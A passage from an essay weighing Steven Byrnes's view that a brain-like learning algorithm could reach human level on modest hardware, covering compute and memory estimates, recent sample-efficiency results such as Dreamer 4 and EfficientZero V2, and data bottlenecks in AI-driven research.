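*The innate part may be hard to find.* Evolution may have needed a vast search to find a short recipe. The recipe may also consist of many unrelated details. The Asterisk article proposes that evolution built many specific cost functions (measures of error that a learner tries to reduce) to train different parts of the cortex. Researchers might have to discover these one at a time. According to the essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, some innate drives may be easy to reproduce, but those that evolution tuned to particular circumstances would probably take a lot of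 computation to relearn. As an example of an easier one, a reward for seeing new things helped the game-playing program Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a set of Atari games.

Byrnes can reply that whatever separates us from chimpanzees evolved quickly, but it built on a brain that had already been through hundreds of millions of years of selection. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* thinks the cortex does roughly what a language model does, and that AI lacks an equivalent of the older regions beneath it. If so, developers would add the missing parts to a language model and would still need its enormous training run.

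*The brain's FLOP may not convert into a chip's FLOP.* Byrnes's sine wave is an easy example because the circuit does something simple that has a known formula. Circuits that learn may have no such shortcut, in which case a computer would have to do most of the computation that the neurons do.

Memory is a more concrete difficulty. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses could hold up to 50 terabytes, roughly 1,600 times the 32 gigabytes or so on a top gaming card. In 2021 Byrnes was considering a system of about 400 chips, which he thought had roughly enough memory. His later claim requires that an adult mind use only a tiny fraction of its synapses' capacity. That may be true, since people remember little of what they see, but counting FLOP can't establish it. Brains also store information where they use it, while a chip spends much of its time and energy fetching data from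 memory.

Byrnes admits that nobody has shown such an algorithm. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and the simulations based on them are only toy models. He compares the search to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote despite a million-dollar prize, to show that a strong incentive doesn't guarantee a quick answer. He expects language models to be only a helpful tool in finding the algorithm, much like a search engine.

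Failure to find the algorithm will become stronger evidence against him as computation gets cheaper. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10^23 FLOP cost about $200,000. At that price, a lifetime's computation costs about $670,000, down from about $10 million in 2019, so many university groups could afford an experiment on that scale.

In the same discussion, one commenter argues that even if Byrnes is right about the algorithm, the first version will probably work badly. It might take 1,000 times a human lifetime's computation to match top experts, so it would appear first on a large cluster, and developers would probably combine it with a language model. The commenter notes that a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, yet it took years of research to get them to work this well. I think this is more likely than a jump straight to a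 single graphics card, since an algorithm with a simple core can still need a lot of tuning.

### Progress on learning from less data

Several groups have recently found ways to learn much more from each example. Some of the best results use a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, so that a program can practise in simulation. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap presented in 2025. Dreamer 4 learned a simulation of the video game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded play, practised inside it, and then found diamonds in the real game, which it had never played. Earlier programs that learned by copying players did substantially worse with 100 times more data. Dreamer 4 did nearly as well when only 100 hours of the recordings showed which keys the player had pressed.

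EfficientZero V2, from 2024, learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. Its mean score was 2.4 times the human benchmark, and its median was 1.3 times. But it did badly at games that require long exploration before any reward, where people benefit from knowing what keys and ladders are for.

Two projects reduced the amount of text a language model needs:

- Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to turn one document into another on the same topic and used it to write extra training text. This recovered up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times more real text would have given on question-answering tests.
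- Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to predict patterns on a grid, each produced by a hidden rule. It then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and this warm-up worked better than one with ten times as much web text.

The headroom that Byrnes and Forethought describe is in computation, but most of these methods save data by using more computation. Dreamer 4 and EfficientZero V2 use it for imagined practice, and Yang's method uses it to generate text. Only the grid patterns clearly saved both data and computation, and the saving was less than a factor of two. The earlier attempts to train on a child's amount of text also used more computation, since they needed enormous models and many passes over the data. A brain uses little data and, if Carlsmith is right, fairly little computation.

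Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in the past few years. He says that each new skill still takes example work from hundreds of human experts, and that a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. This is a problem for the view that the whole gap exists because pre-training substitutes for evolution. If that were right, a pre-trained model should learn like an educated person, who doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games show that finished models can learn quickly from their input, so Patel's criticism applies mainly to learning that changes a model's parameters.

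In reply to the sample-efficiency essay, Byrnes proposed a harder test, in which a general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds and must then learn to drive from 30 hours of lessons. He says no existing algorithm could pass. The essay's writer thinks there is about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. That is a small fraction of what self-driving companies have collected but around 600 times as much as a teenager's lessons.

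AI systems might discover a more efficient algorithm themselves, but their own inefficient learning could slow the search. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* notes that the first AI to match human researchers will rely heavily on the large body of writing about transformers, the network design behind today's language models. No comparable body of writing will exist for a technique that AI has just invented. Forethought expects various data shortages to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. The slowdown would probably be worst for an algorithm as unfamiliar as the one Byrnes has in mind, since writing about transformers would help least there.
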